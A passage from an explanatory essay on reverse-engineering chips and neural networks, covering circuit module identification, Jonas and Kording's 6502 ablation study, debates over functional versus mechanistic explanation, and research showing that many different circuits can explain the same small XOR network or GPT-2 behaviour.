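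The second step, *module identification*, assigns a function to each group, usually by comparing it with a library of known circuits. A program can compare the wiring, which is quick but misses a familiar function in an unfamiliar form. It can instead compare what the circuits compute, but then it has to match the inputs of one circuit to those of the other. For arithmetic circuits, one clue is that a number's rightmost digits can affect more digits of the answer than its leftmost digits can, because of carries. Setting one input at a time to 1 and recording the outputs provides another clue.

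A match of this kind is still a guess, which a program can try to prove with a *SAT solver*. The solver searches for an input on which the unknown group and the library circuit give different outputs, or proves that there is none. This works well when the two circuits have many equivalent internal points, because the solver can compare them piece by piece. It may fail on two multipliers built in different ways, even small ones.

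Such methods can identify much of a circuit without human help. In *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues (2014) identified the function of 45% to 93% of the gates in their test circuits. But Azriel and colleagues warn that such percentages can be misleading. Adders and memories account for many gates and are easy to find because they are repetitive, while the small, irregular control logic probably contains more of the information.

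The third step, *algorithmic recovery*, is an attempt to work out what the modules do together over time. For a circuit with a limited number of states, a program can start from the state after a reset, apply every possible input to find the next states, and repeat this from each new state. With i inputs, this takes 2ⁱ trials per state. The last step, which Karadağ and colleagues call *sensemaking*, is to interpret the recovered procedure in the setting where the chip is used. They found only proposals for experts to do this by hand.

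### Learned guesses and proofs

A program can also learn to recognise modules from examples. *ReVEAL* (Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) does this for multipliers that a design tool has optimised. Optimisation blurs the boundaries between the original blocks. A multiplier multiplies individual digits, reduces the resulting products to two numbers, and adds those two. Each of these three stages has several standard designs.

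Their program identifies the first stage by a fixed rule and the other two with a *graph neural network*. This network describes each gate with a list of numbers, which it updates three times using averages over the gates that feed that gate and the gates it feeds. It then averages these lists over all the gates and picks a design. Finally, a solver compares the circuit with a multiplier that has the predicted design and that another program has already proved correct.

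Chen and colleagues trained the network on multipliers of 32 to 60 bits and tested it on 64, 128 and 256 bits. It was 100% accurate on the second stage and 85% accurate on the last, where the right design was among its top three guesses 98% of the time. The fixed rule was right every time. With these guesses, the solver proved 255 of 256 multipliers of 64 and 128 bits correct, while the best older method they ran proved 191.

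A wrong guess can make the proof much slower, but it does not make the program accept a wrong circuit. In a test on one 64-bit multiplier, the proof took 3 seconds with the right design for the final adder and almost an hour and a half with a *carry look-ahead* adder in its place. With a ripple-carry adder, which was also a wrong guess, it again took about 3 seconds. A successful proof therefore establishes only that both circuits multiply, not that the guess about the design was right.

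The results are weaker for less regular circuits. Azriel and colleagues describe an earlier network that was 97 to 99% accurate at detecting whether a circuit contained a multiplier, but only 75 to 80% accurate at sorting circuits into nine types. A program for finding the registers that hold a circuit's state was between 24 and 100% accurate on designs of 4,000 to 50,000 gates. *RELIC-GNN* (2025) applies a graph neural network to the same task in netlists of millions of gates.

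Azriel and colleagues suspected that a shortage of example circuits was limiting this work. *Wrong Code, Right Structure* (2026) tries to address the shortage with designs written by a language model, on the view that a design can contain errors and still have a realistic structure. The training data labels each gate with the module it came from, and the network learns to recover those labels after the module boundaries are removed. It therefore learns the designer's labels, which need not be the only good way to describe what the gates do.

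We should be cautious about most of the accuracy figures in this field. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 papers, mostly because not enough material was available for the others. Almost all the methods also assume a netlist without errors, which is unrealistic for one reconstructed from photographs of a chip.

### What "it multiplies" leaves open

Cummins's two multiplying machines also show that proving a circuit multiplies doesn't explain how it multiplies. One uses the school method of partial products and the other uses repeated addition, and from outside only their timing distinguishes them. The repeated adder takes about nine times as long to multiply by 99 as by 11. The school-method machine takes about the same time for both, because both multipliers have two digits, but its time jumps when the multiplier reaches 100.

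Cummins called the steady increase in the repeated adder's time an incidental effect. Nobody builds a multiplier to produce this effect, but it is evidence about the method the machine uses. That evidence is inconclusive because the third machine delays its answers to imitate the repeated adder. Cummins suggested ways to detect the imitation. Some damage might disable the delay but leave the multiplication intact, or the machine might take so long to calculate the right delay for very large numbers that the imitation failed.

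The multiplier in *ISCAS-89 s344/s349 4x4 Add-Shift Multiplier* has about 175 gates, and a counter takes it through six steps. It loads a number in the first step, adds and shifts in the next four, and signals in the last that it is ready. To multiply 13 by 11 (1011 in binary), it in effect adds the partial products 13, 26, 0 and 104 to get 143. c6288 also adds partial products, but it has separate adders for each row of them, while the smaller circuit uses one four-bit adder four times.

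Both c6288 and the smaller circuit multiply by adding partial products, but that description doesn't identify which parts do the adding. In c6288, we can point to the adders that handle a particular partial product. The smaller circuit uses the same adder for all of them, so we also have to say when it handles each one. Cummins kept the analysis of a task separate from the analysis of a system's components for this sort of reason. With a netlist, we can find which parts do the adding by following the wires, so timing is mainly useful when we can't look inside the machine.

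### Whether understanding the parts adds up

People who work on AI safety have debated a more general version of the problem. One argument is that understanding a system's parts and how they connect does not guarantee understanding the whole. For example, someone can understand how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor, how to write a compiler for it, and how to program and train a neural network, and still not understand what happens inside the trained network.

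Some proposals would divide a network among, say, ten thousand researchers and have each explain one small piece. The more pieces there are, the more of the work consists of combining the explanations. Checking each part separately can also miss safety problems. Someone who watched every logic gate in a computer would see nothing wrong while it ran a malicious program, because each gate would be working normally.

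One reply is that the argument shows only that understanding the parts *need not* give you an understanding of the whole. Engineers can choose to combine parts so that it does, and they have built enormous systems that people understand. Critics of this reply doubt that we understand those systems as well as we think. We may know enough to use them but too little to guarantee that they are safe.

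Another reply is that it depends on the number of parts and on their *interfaces*, the ways one part can affect another. If the interfaces allow few unexpected interactions, we can probably combine a great many parts before we lose track. Others add that we arrive at useful summaries of larger parts by understanding the smaller ones. For example, once we know how transistors work, we can treat a group of them as a memory and stop thinking about the transistors.

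The ISCAS-85 circuits support the second reply fairly well. Each adder in c6288 passes only a sum digit and a carry to its neighbours, so an explanation of one adder can be reused across the grid, and the circuit is easy to understand despite its size. But clean interfaces are not enough on their own. M9 is small, and the team knew exactly which signals went in and came out, yet they could not find its purpose, probably because they did not know what machine c3540 was meant for.

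Design tools often merge logic from neighbouring modules to save gates, so the boundaries that helped the designer may not exist in the finished chip. An investigator can still expect that the design once had boundaries. A trained neural network may never have had any, because training usually does nothing to keep the work of different parts separate.

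## Neuroscience methods tried on a microprocessor

Engineers who recover modules from a netlist already know what an adder looks like. Neuroscientists have no catalogue of standard brain circuits, so they use more general methods, such as damaging a part to see what the animal can no longer do, or recording activity and looking for patterns in it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tries several of these methods on a chip that engineers already understood, to compare the results with the right answer.

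### The chip, the simulation and the games

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I computer. An almost identical version ran the Atari game console. A group called Visual6502 dissolved the casings of several chips in hot sulfuric acid, photographed the silicon through microscopes, and produced a netlist of 3,510 transistors. Each transistor works as a switch that connects two wires when the voltage on a third is high.

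A program can use this netlist and the law of a transistor to calculate the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run commercial video games. This explanation by derivation is about as complete as anyone could want. But the simulation produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, and none of it shows what any transistor is for.

Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods would lead to the functional explanation that computer science students learn. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other modules on and off. Registers hold a few bytes of data, and an ALU does arithmetic on them. The result goes back to a register or to memory, and the cycle repeats. Each module has its own explanation at a lower level. The ALU contains an adder made of one-digit adders. These are made of gates, which are made of transistors.

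Three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, served as the chip's "behaviours". The chip started each game and ran it for ten simulated seconds, long enough to draw over 250 frames. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow and had no joystick.

### Patterns in the wiring and the activity

In one analysis, Jonas and Kording sorted the transistors around three of the registers by their pattern of connections, much as neuroscientists look for types of cell. They found several groups, including transistors that hold a value from one tick of the clock to the next and others that mostly work as inverters. The groups do differ, but only in wiring, since all the transistors are physically of one type. Jonas and Kording thought the groups left them far from understanding how the processor works.

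Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its *tuning curve*, a graph of how often it fires against some feature of what the animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a firing, and plotted its firing rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they present is directly related to it. Those transistors were probably more active at some stages of the game than at others, and the brightness of the picture also changed with the stage.

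They also looked for correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet the number that switched on together differed from what independent transistors would produce. Recordings from real neurons show the same combination. An XOR gate shows how it can arise in logic circuits. If the gate receives two random bits, its output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given either input alone, so no two of the three signals are correlated, even though any two determine the third.

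Averaging the activity over small regions of the chip produced rhythms much like brain waves, which Jonas and Kording regard as a by-product of the computation. They then tested whether past activity in one region helped predict later activity in another. The test correctly suggested that the decoder influences the chip's status bits. When the chip ran Pitfall, however, the test missed the influence of the accumulator, a register used in arithmetic, on the other registers.

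The last analysis used *dimensionality reduction*, which summarises many signals with a few. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six signals, choosing six by hand because it gave the clearest results. They then compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the six closely followed the processor's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Someone who had never seen a processor would learn that it has a clock, but not how it carries out an instruction.

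### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording also ablated each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of forcing one transistor on | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game stopped | 1,565 |
| One game stopped | 186 |
| Two games stopped | 200 |
| All three games stopped | 1,560 |

(The published figures add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly wrong.)

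The experiment showed that 186 transistors are each necessary for only one game, but Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors.

The five-gate half adder shows how both can be the case. Suppose it were part of a processor, and each NAND gate contained two transistors in series, one for each input, which pull the output to 0 only when both are on. Forcing on the transistor controlled by input a in gate N1 makes N1 output NOT b. The circuit still gets 0 + 0, 1 + 0 and 1 + 1 right, but for 0 + 1 it outputs a sum of 0 and a carry of 1, which together represent two. If Donkey Kong is the only game that needs this circuit to add 0 and 1 in that order before its first frame, forcing the transistor on will stop Donkey Kong and no other game.

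Now suppose we disable the same transistor, so that it never conducts. N1 then always outputs 1, and the circuit gives a wrong answer only for 1 + 1. This error might stop Space Invaders instead. So the game the transistor appears to be "for" depends on how the experimenter breaks it.

The transistor helps pull N1's output to 0 when both inputs are 1. Together with the wiring and the games' programs, this explains the effect of each ablation. We can't infer what the transistor does from those effects, because removing any of many different parts could stop Donkey Kong and spare the other two games. The label also fails Cummins's test for a function, since a function has to be something the part can do, and a single switch can't run Donkey Kong. Testing a fourth game might also show that the label is wrong, because that game could need the same transistor.

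The other rows of the table need similar care. A transistor whose removal stops all three games may belong to the clock, or to an instruction that every game uses. One whose removal stops none of them may still serve an instruction that no game needed before its first frame.

### Whether the test was fair

One objection is that video games are the wrong behaviours to study, because each uses many of the processor's abilities at once. Jonas and Kording largely agree, and say that ablation would have told them more if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. In the half adder, for instance, testing the four sums separately would show that the damaged transistor affects only 0 + 1, which is a clue to its place in the circuit. They used whole games because neuroscientists can rarely get an animal to use just one ability. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* relates the study to the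 wider question of whether examining the processor is the best way to discover the processes that govern behaviour.

Forcing on one transistor at a time may also be the wrong intervention, because another part may compensate. Larger ablations would help, and Jonas and Kording accept that removing the console's whole graphics chip might roughly separate some functions. But they consider locating a function only the first step towards understanding it.

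A designed chip may also be a poor stand-in for a brain, which evolved, does far more in parallel, and has neurons with many more inputs than a transistor. Jonas and Kording advise caution for these reasons, but argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time, and researchers can run any experiment on it.

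The 6502 is a general-purpose processor, which seems to make the ablations look worse than they would on a brain. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ only in the program in the cartridge, so no part of the processor could be specific to a game, whereas a brain may well have parts that are specific to one task. Jonas and Kording say that a large mammal's brain is far more specialised than the chip. The study is therefore strong evidence that these methods can suggest functions that don't exist, but weaker evidence about how often they do so in brains.

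Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* outlines a better approach to the chip, which is to test each module separately, describe what it does, and combine the descriptions using the wiring. Programs that recover modules from netlists already do something like this for other chips. The approach is hard to apply to the brain because nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy of them. According to *A dynamical perspective*, biologists who study gene regulation in single cells may be in a similar position, with many measurements but often no satisfying account of the mechanism.

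### How neuroscientists assign functions

Mace (2025), in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, examined how neuroscientists decide what a part of a brain circuit is for. One way is to appeal to earlier research. If influential studies have found that a region stores memories, and a new experiment on that region changes how an animal remembers, researchers conclude that the region was storing memories there too. The other way is *subtractive analysis*, in which researchers try to rule out candidate functions, for example by varying the task to see which one still fits the results.

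Mace's main example is the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, which is a brain region involved in memory. In experiments published in 2012 and 2013, researchers in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory modified cells in the dentate gyrus of mice so that light would activate them. They chose cells that had been active while a mouse explored one box, and later activated those cells while the mouse received foot shocks in a different box. When they put the mouse back in the first box, it froze in fear, although it had never been shocked there.

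The researchers concluded that the cells stored the memory of A. They had chosen the dentate gyrus because earlier studies had located stored memories there. But Mace lists six functions that fit the result. The right-hand column below gives one rough way each could explain it.

| What the cells might do | Why the mouse might freeze in A |
|---|---|
| Store the whole memory of A | Activating them recalls A, and the shock becomes part of the memory |
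| Store part of the memory | The part brings back the rest from elsewhere |
| Hold an index to a memory stored in the cortex | Activating the index retrieves that memory |
| Keep similar memories apart | The shock becomes linked to the signal that marks A as different |
| Complete a memory from a fragment | The cells rebuild the memory of A during the shock |
| Adjust the activity of some other region | The other region recalls A more readily |

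The first and third can't both be true, since the memory is either in these cells or in the cortex. Fear conditioning also requires the mouse to perceive the box, feel the shock, link the two and express its fear, so freezing is a coarse measure of any one of these abilities.

In 2017, Bernier and colleagues switched off the dentate gyrus in mice at different times. Doing this during training interfered with learning, but doing it later, in the box where the mice had received shocks, did not prevent them from remembering. This is evidence against the idea that the whole memory is in these cells and that recalling it depends on their activity.

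The researchers added a second, similar box in which nothing bad happened. With the dentate gyrus off, mice that had not seen the safe box before froze in it more than normal mice did, and mice that already knew the safe box froze less than normal in the dangerous one. Both groups seemed to confuse the boxes, so the dentate gyrus probably helps tell similar places apart during recall. This is much better evidence for a function than the freezing in A, because the experiment compared two situations in which the candidate functions predict different behavior.

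Mace identifies two general obstacles to this kind of work. Neuroscientists can't hold the rest of a circuit steady while they change one part, and their experiments can only distinguish among functions that someone has already thought of. Jonas and Kording could control every transistor in the 6502, so they faced only the second obstacle, which seems more basic. They note that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. Testing a candidate function can be quick. For example, four combinations of inputs are enough to check whether a module is a half adder.

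Mace suggests varying experiments more, even if this means relying somewhat less on the standard procedures that make results comparable between laboratories. Mace is undecided about whether neuroscientists are currently justified in ascribing the functions they do, but sees many reasons for optimism.

### Whether a functional explanation is only a sketch

Suppose that researchers do find the right functions. Philosophers disagree about whether these would explain the system by themselves. In 2011, Piccinini and another philosopher, Carl Craver, argued that they would not. They compared explanation by function with *mechanistic explanation*, which identifies a system's parts, what each part does, and how they are arranged in space and time. Piccinini's *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches* gives a summary of their argument, which runs roughly:

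1. An explanation by function omits some facts about the structure of the system.
2. Adding those facts turns it into a full mechanistic explanation.
3. So an explanation by function is an incomplete mechanistic explanation, or a "sketch" of one.

Psychologists usually explain mental abilities by function, so psychology would then not be separate from neuroscience.

Piccinini and Craver supported this by pointing out that function and structure constrain each other, in a passage quoted in De Vivo's *Reconciling New Mechanism and Psychological Explanation* (2016). For example, the multiplier c6288 has 2,406 gates and would need about 4,800 transistors at two per gate. The 6502 has 3,510 transistors in total, so we can reject any functional explanation of it that includes a multiplier of that design. Craver also worried that without real parts to check against, we could not distinguish how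 a system actually works from how it might work.

Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, replies that the difference between "might" and "does" is a matter of evidence, which need not come from anatomy. If we explain a child's ability to divide in terms of abilities to copy numbers, multiply and so on, we can test the child for each of those separately. Weiskopf holds that a model explains if the evidence supports it and we can use it to work out what would happen if things were different, even if its components don't match physical parts. For instance, one model of how people recognise objects contains links that carry signals at infinite speed. The brain has no such links, but they represent the fact that distant groups of neurons fire in step. Adding detail to such a model might only ever give a finer description of functions, not a description of neurons.

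*Mechanism or Bust?* (Shapiro, 2017) also defends the independence of functional explanation. According to *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025), Shapiro uses an experiment that Saul Sternberg reported in 1969. People saw a list of digits and then said whether another digit had been on it. They took equally long to answer yes and no. Suppose the list has six digits and each comparison takes 40 milliseconds. Someone who stopped at the first match would take 140 milliseconds on average for a yes (3.5 comparisons) and 240 for a no (six comparisons). Equal times suggest that people compare the new digit with the whole list in both cases. This explains the equal times without mentioning any part of the brain.

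Rumana accepts that the sketch argument fails for limited questions like these, but defends it for a full explanation of a single piece of behaviour, because a full explanation must include everything that made a difference. Even then, Rumana thinks the argument may depend on what a task is. If the instructions, and not the person's brain, determine which answers are correct, then explaining how people give correct answers involves something outside the mechanism.

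*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* raises a different objection. Piccinini and Craver claim that psychologists' explanations are sketches, but their reasons concern how psychologists ought to support those explanations, not what the explanations already are. Better evidence would be a record of psychologists gradually replacing functional terms with the names of brain structures.

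We can test both positions on the 6502, because its block diagram of fetching, decoding, registers and arithmetic is a functional explanation we know is right. In some ways the diagram fits the description of a sketch very well. Each box corresponds to a known area of silicon, and an engineer can fill it in with adders, then gates, then transistors. The added detail also explains things the diagram can't, such as why Donkey Kong stops when a particular transistor is forced on. The finished explanation would contain the functions and everything a derivation needs.

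But the diagram explains a good deal even before anyone adds the structural details. If a program adds 1 to a score of 9, the score becomes 10 because the decoder sets the ALU to add and the result goes back to memory. A list of transistors would not help someone who wants to know why the score is 10 and not 11. Jonas and Kording had a transistor-by-transistor simulation, which includes almost all the structure, and they still had to look for the functions. Structural detail is therefore not enough to complete an explanation, whether or not the sketch argument is right.

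De Vivo suggests, as a compromise, that psychology can answer its own questions in its own terms even if its explanations are of the same kind as those of neuroscience, and even if evidence about the brain leads psychologists to revise those explanations. Similarly, a programmer can use the block diagram without knowing about transistors, although an engineer who doubted the diagram would be wise to check it against the netlist.

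The 6502 is a poor test of Weiskopf's stronger claim, that functional components need not match physical ones, because the chip's designers gave each module its own area. The games are a better test. Donkey Kong needs a routine to move its barrels, and an explanation of the game would treat this routine as a component. Yet no part of the processor is devoted to barrels, since the same ALU also adds up the score. Piccinini and Craver could fairly reply that the routine is still a physical arrangement of instructions in the cartridge, used by the processor at particular times. But then a component can be spread over two chips and share most of its parts with other components. Weiskopf objects to using the word "part" this broadly, because it then becomes unclear what makes an explanation mechanistic.

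## A tiny neural network that computes XOR

Jonas and Kording could check their results because people designed the 6502 and know what its modules do. Nobody designs the inside of a trained neural network, so we usually have no right answer to compare an explanation with. But if the network is small enough, we can write down every candidate explanation and count how many pass the usual tests. In 2025, Méloux and three colleagues did this with tiny networks they had trained on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Their main example was XOR.

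They wanted to know whether explanations of networks are *identifiable*, meaning that the tests leave only one standing.

### A network with two ways of computing XOR

We can build a network by hand to see how several explanations might fit it. The network has inputs a and b and four neurons between the inputs and the output. As before, f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

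- P = f(a − b)
- Q = f(b − a)
- R = f(a + b)
- S = f(a + b − 1)
- output = P + Q + R − 2S

We read the output as 1 if it is above 0.5 and as 0 otherwise.

| a | b | P | Q | R | S | Output | Read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas give the output for any pair of numbers, so the explanation by derivation is complete. The functions of the neurons are less clear. P and Q together would compute XOR without R and S, because P is positive only when a alone is 1 and Q only when b alone is 1. R and S together would also compute it without P and Q, because R is positive when at least one input is 1 and S cancels R when both are. There are 16 ways to choose which neurons to keep and which to set to zero. Six of them give the right answer on all four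 rows, and no neuron is kept in all six.

### Starting from the circuit or from the formula

Méloux and colleagues distinguished two strategies for explaining a network. In *where-then-what*, researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what its neurons do. In *what-then-where*, they first write down an algorithm that might produce the behaviour and then look for the places in the network that carry out its steps.

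The first strategy uses two tests. One is *circuit error*, the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the whole network's. If we keep only R, the outputs on the four rows are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The last is wrong, so the circuit error is 1/4. If we keep S as well, the error falls to 0.

The other test applies to the interpretation of a circuit. A *mapping* assigns a neuron a logic gate and specifies which of its activations count as 0 and which as 1. The mapping is *consistent* if each neuron's value is always what its gate would output. For R and S, we can count every positive activation as 1. R is then an OR gate, S is an AND gate, and the output is R AND NOT S. If we instead count R as 1 only when its activation is 2, R and S both count as 0 on the first two rows, but the output differs between those rows. This mapping is inconsistent because a gate can't give different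 outputs for the same inputs.

One circuit can have several consistent mappings. We can read the output as either an OR gate or an XOR gate on P and Q, because P and Q are never both 1. We can also swap 0 and 1 in our reading of P, Q or both, as we did with the voltages in the half adder. That makes eight consistent mappings for a circuit of two neurons.

What-then-where relies on *interchange interventions*, which replace a neuron's activation with the one it has for a different input. Suppose our algorithm is (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), and we think S holds the value of a AND b. We run the network on the inputs 0 and 1, but give S the activation it has for 1 and 1. The output drops from 2 to 0. The formula also gives 0 if we set a AND b to 1. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps on which the network and the formula agree. For S it is 100%, since they agree for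 all 16 pairs of inputs.

Now suppose that P holds the value of the first half of the formula (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a). The accuracy is then 13 out of 16, or 81%. The failures occur when the inputs are 1 and 0 and we replace P's activation with 0. The formula gives 0, but the network still outputs 1 because R is active. So the circuit of P and Q passes both tests of the first strategy, but the same account of P fails the second strategy's test.

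### More than 45,000 explanations

Méloux and colleagues trained an XOR network with two hidden layers (the layers between the inputs and the output) of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits with no circuit error. These circuits averaged about 536 consistent mappings each, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total. For the other strategy, they listed 56 candidate formulas and searched the network for each one. Four formulas had a mapping with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and a single formula could fit the network in more than one place.

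What-then-where was therefore much more selective, but it still left four algorithms where a researcher would like one. Some of the variety is probably harmless, because exchanging 0 and 1 inside a circuit mostly just changes the notation. But the 85 circuits include different neurons and connections, and the four formulas have different intermediate steps. Someone who found only one of these explanations could not tell from the tests that there were others.

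The weights determine the network's output for every input and the effect of every intervention, so the problem is not missing information. The tests use too little of the information in the weights to choose between contradictory claims about the functions of the network's parts.

The problem remained when Méloux and colleagues used larger networks, trained for longer, added noise, or trained one network on several functions at once. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* examines what makes the problem better or worse, also in small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Networks with larger hidden layers had significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that favour sparse networks, for example by penalising large weights, were only weakly related to having a single circuit. Networks trained on simpler tasks tended to use one causal pathway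 but had more redundant circuits.

Méloux and colleagues discussed three possible responses:

- Accept that a network can have many explanations, and ask only that an explanation help people predict and change what the network does.
- Adopt stricter criteria that rule out more candidates.
- Require an explanation to satisfy several different kinds of criteria at once.

The first response fits Cummins's account quite well, since on that account a function is always relative to an analysis. The hand-built network also gives the response some support, because "P and Q compute XOR" and "R and S compute XOR" are both true of the network and conflict only if each is taken as the complete explanation. But Cummins also thought that an explanation could get every output right and still describe a different system, and usefulness for prediction would not rule that out.

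For the second response, an obvious idea is to prefer the smallest circuit, but there are several ways to define "smallest". Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four, using a toy circuit that combines six signals by XOR. With inputs x and y, the signals are:

- v₁ = y
- v₂ = x
- v₃ = x
- v₄ = x XOR y
- v₅ = x XOR y
- v₆ = y XOR y, which is always 0

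The two copies of x cancel, and so do the two copies of x XOR y, so the output is y.

| Kind of circuit | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is some part whose removal breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

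The circuit in the second example is misleadingly large, because removing v₂ or v₃ alone breaks it, but removing both leaves v₁, which works by itself. Five circuits are subset-minimal here, and only the strictest definition picks out one. Even that definition can leave a tie. In the hand-built network, the circuit made of P and Q is the same size as the one made of R and S, and no single neuron is enough.

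### Testing circuits on other inputs

Four rows are very little evidence, and circuits that give the same outputs on all of them may give different outputs on other inputs. The neurons in the hand-built network accept any numbers, so we can try inputs between 0 and 1 or far outside that range.

| Inputs | Whole network | P and Q alone | R and S alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1, read as 1 | 0, read as 0 | 1, read as 1 |
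| 0 and 10 | 2, read as 1 | 10, read as 1 | −8, read as 0 |

These inputs distinguish the two circuits, but each circuit matches the whole network on one pair and fails on the other, so we would have to decide which inputs matter more.

In 2026, another group of researchers found the same problem in trained networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each to compute XOR, then checked every circuit in it. Several circuits matched XOR on the four standard inputs, and many of these were not contained in one another. Choosing the circuit with the fewest connections did not identify a single one, because some circuits that tied for the fewest were wired differently.

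They then compared the two best candidates, circuits 34 and 44, on noisy inputs and on unusual ones such as 0 and 10. With noisy inputs, every circuit sometimes gave a different answer from the network. Circuit 34 matched the network's final 0 or 1 slightly more often than circuit 44, but its numerical output seemed to follow the network's less closely around the input (0, 0). The unusual inputs didn't show which circuit was better either.

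The researchers trained the first network on noisy inputs and another almost without noise. The second network's circuits differed more, but the tests ranked them inconsistently. Circuit 44 handled noise better than circuit 47, which did better on unusual inputs. With noisy inputs, some circuits computed XOR better than the whole network did, probably because training on four exact points leaves the network's behaviour elsewhere almost unconstrained. The researchers suggested that comparing outputs reveals less about circuits when the network approximates the task poorly, though they studied only toy networks.

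Later posts in the series describe interventions. When the researchers changed a neuron that the circuit shared with the whole network, circuit 34 predicted the network's response a little better than circuit 44. More extreme changes were less informative because most circuits passed. The neurons' response levels off for large inputs, so the circuits probably all reached the same flat region. The researchers also changed neurons outside each circuit, which should make no difference if the circuit explains the behaviour. Ordinary values had little effect, but extreme ones broke every circuit.

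The researchers got their clearest result by mixing activations from two different inputs. Many circuits passed tests of whether they were sufficient or necessary for the right answer. Only circuit 34 came out best when the researchers also checked whether the other neurons could produce the answer without the circuit, and whether changing those neurons could spoil the answer. In the hand-built network, P and Q would fail the first of these two checks, because R and S can produce the answer without them.

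So the third response, combining different kinds of test, made real progress in this case but did not leave a unique explanation. Circuit 34 is a set of neurons, and several versions of it with different connections between those neurons scored the same.

### Whether the same thing happens in language models

One could object that networks with a handful of neurons are too artificial to tell us much. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) addressed this objection in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* by studying GPT-2, an early model that continues text. The model had to complete a sentence by choosing the correct name from two. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

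The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of roughly 32,500, and shared only 96. Each completed every test sentence correctly with all other connections set to zero. Chen and colleagues call the overlap close to chance, although two random sets of those sizes would share only about 46. As they collected up to 20 circuits, the number of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with three connections, and could still find good circuits after ruling out any one of the three. They conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to carry out a task, and should no longer count as *the* mechanism.

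When they removed the first circuit's connections and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 connections the circuits share matter a great deal, or the second circuit works differently when the rest of the network is active. The second possibility would violate the first condition for a derivation, that connecting a part does not change its law. A circuit's success in isolation is therefore weak evidence about what it contributes to the working network.

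*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion. The task was to copy a repeated sequence, so a model that had seen A B C D and later A B C should produce D. The researchers varied only how common the copied words were, and extracted 75 circuits from five language models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. The circuits for rare words were larger and had different connections. But connections that appeared only in the circuits for rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In every model but the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance.

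Repeated searches with equally common words also gave different circuits. The search program removes connections one at a time, so when two connections can do the same job, a small difference in the examples can decide which one it keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore regard the circuits as samples from a large set of circuits that all do the same thing. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests found two mechanisms in those networks. If they are right, researchers may disagree about which connections are in a circuit and still agree about its function. However, they studied whole components and did not look for differences at a finer level.

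Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, returned to complete enumeration, but within a chosen group of 12 neurons. The questions had two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. When the 12 neurons are set to their activations for the first step alone, the model tends to answer "France" instead of "Paris". Yavuz made this change to all 4,096 subsets of the group for each question in three small language models. Between one and eight neurons were enough to make the model prefer the wrong answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group had this effect, two subsets that shared no neurons each had it too.

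This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence in its answer was lowest, and in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz treats the pattern as exploratory, partly because the cutoff between the two groups was chosen after some of the results had been seen. The experiment also identifies neurons that can change an answer, but these may not be the neurons that normally produce it.

In a second experiment, on simpler questions about capitals, the effect of changing 12 selected neurons depended on the type of intervention. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they probably supply something that every capital question requires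 and carry no information about Paris. The zeroing result alone would have looked like good evidence that they help recall the capital.

The search method has a similar influence. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varies several settings of a search program at once and obtains many different circuits from the smallest version of GPT-2. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from the result of Méloux and colleagues and examines its practical consequences when somebody submits a circuit as evidence about a model. It concludes that such evidence does not hold under reasonable changes to the analysis.

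### Why enumeration stops at small networks

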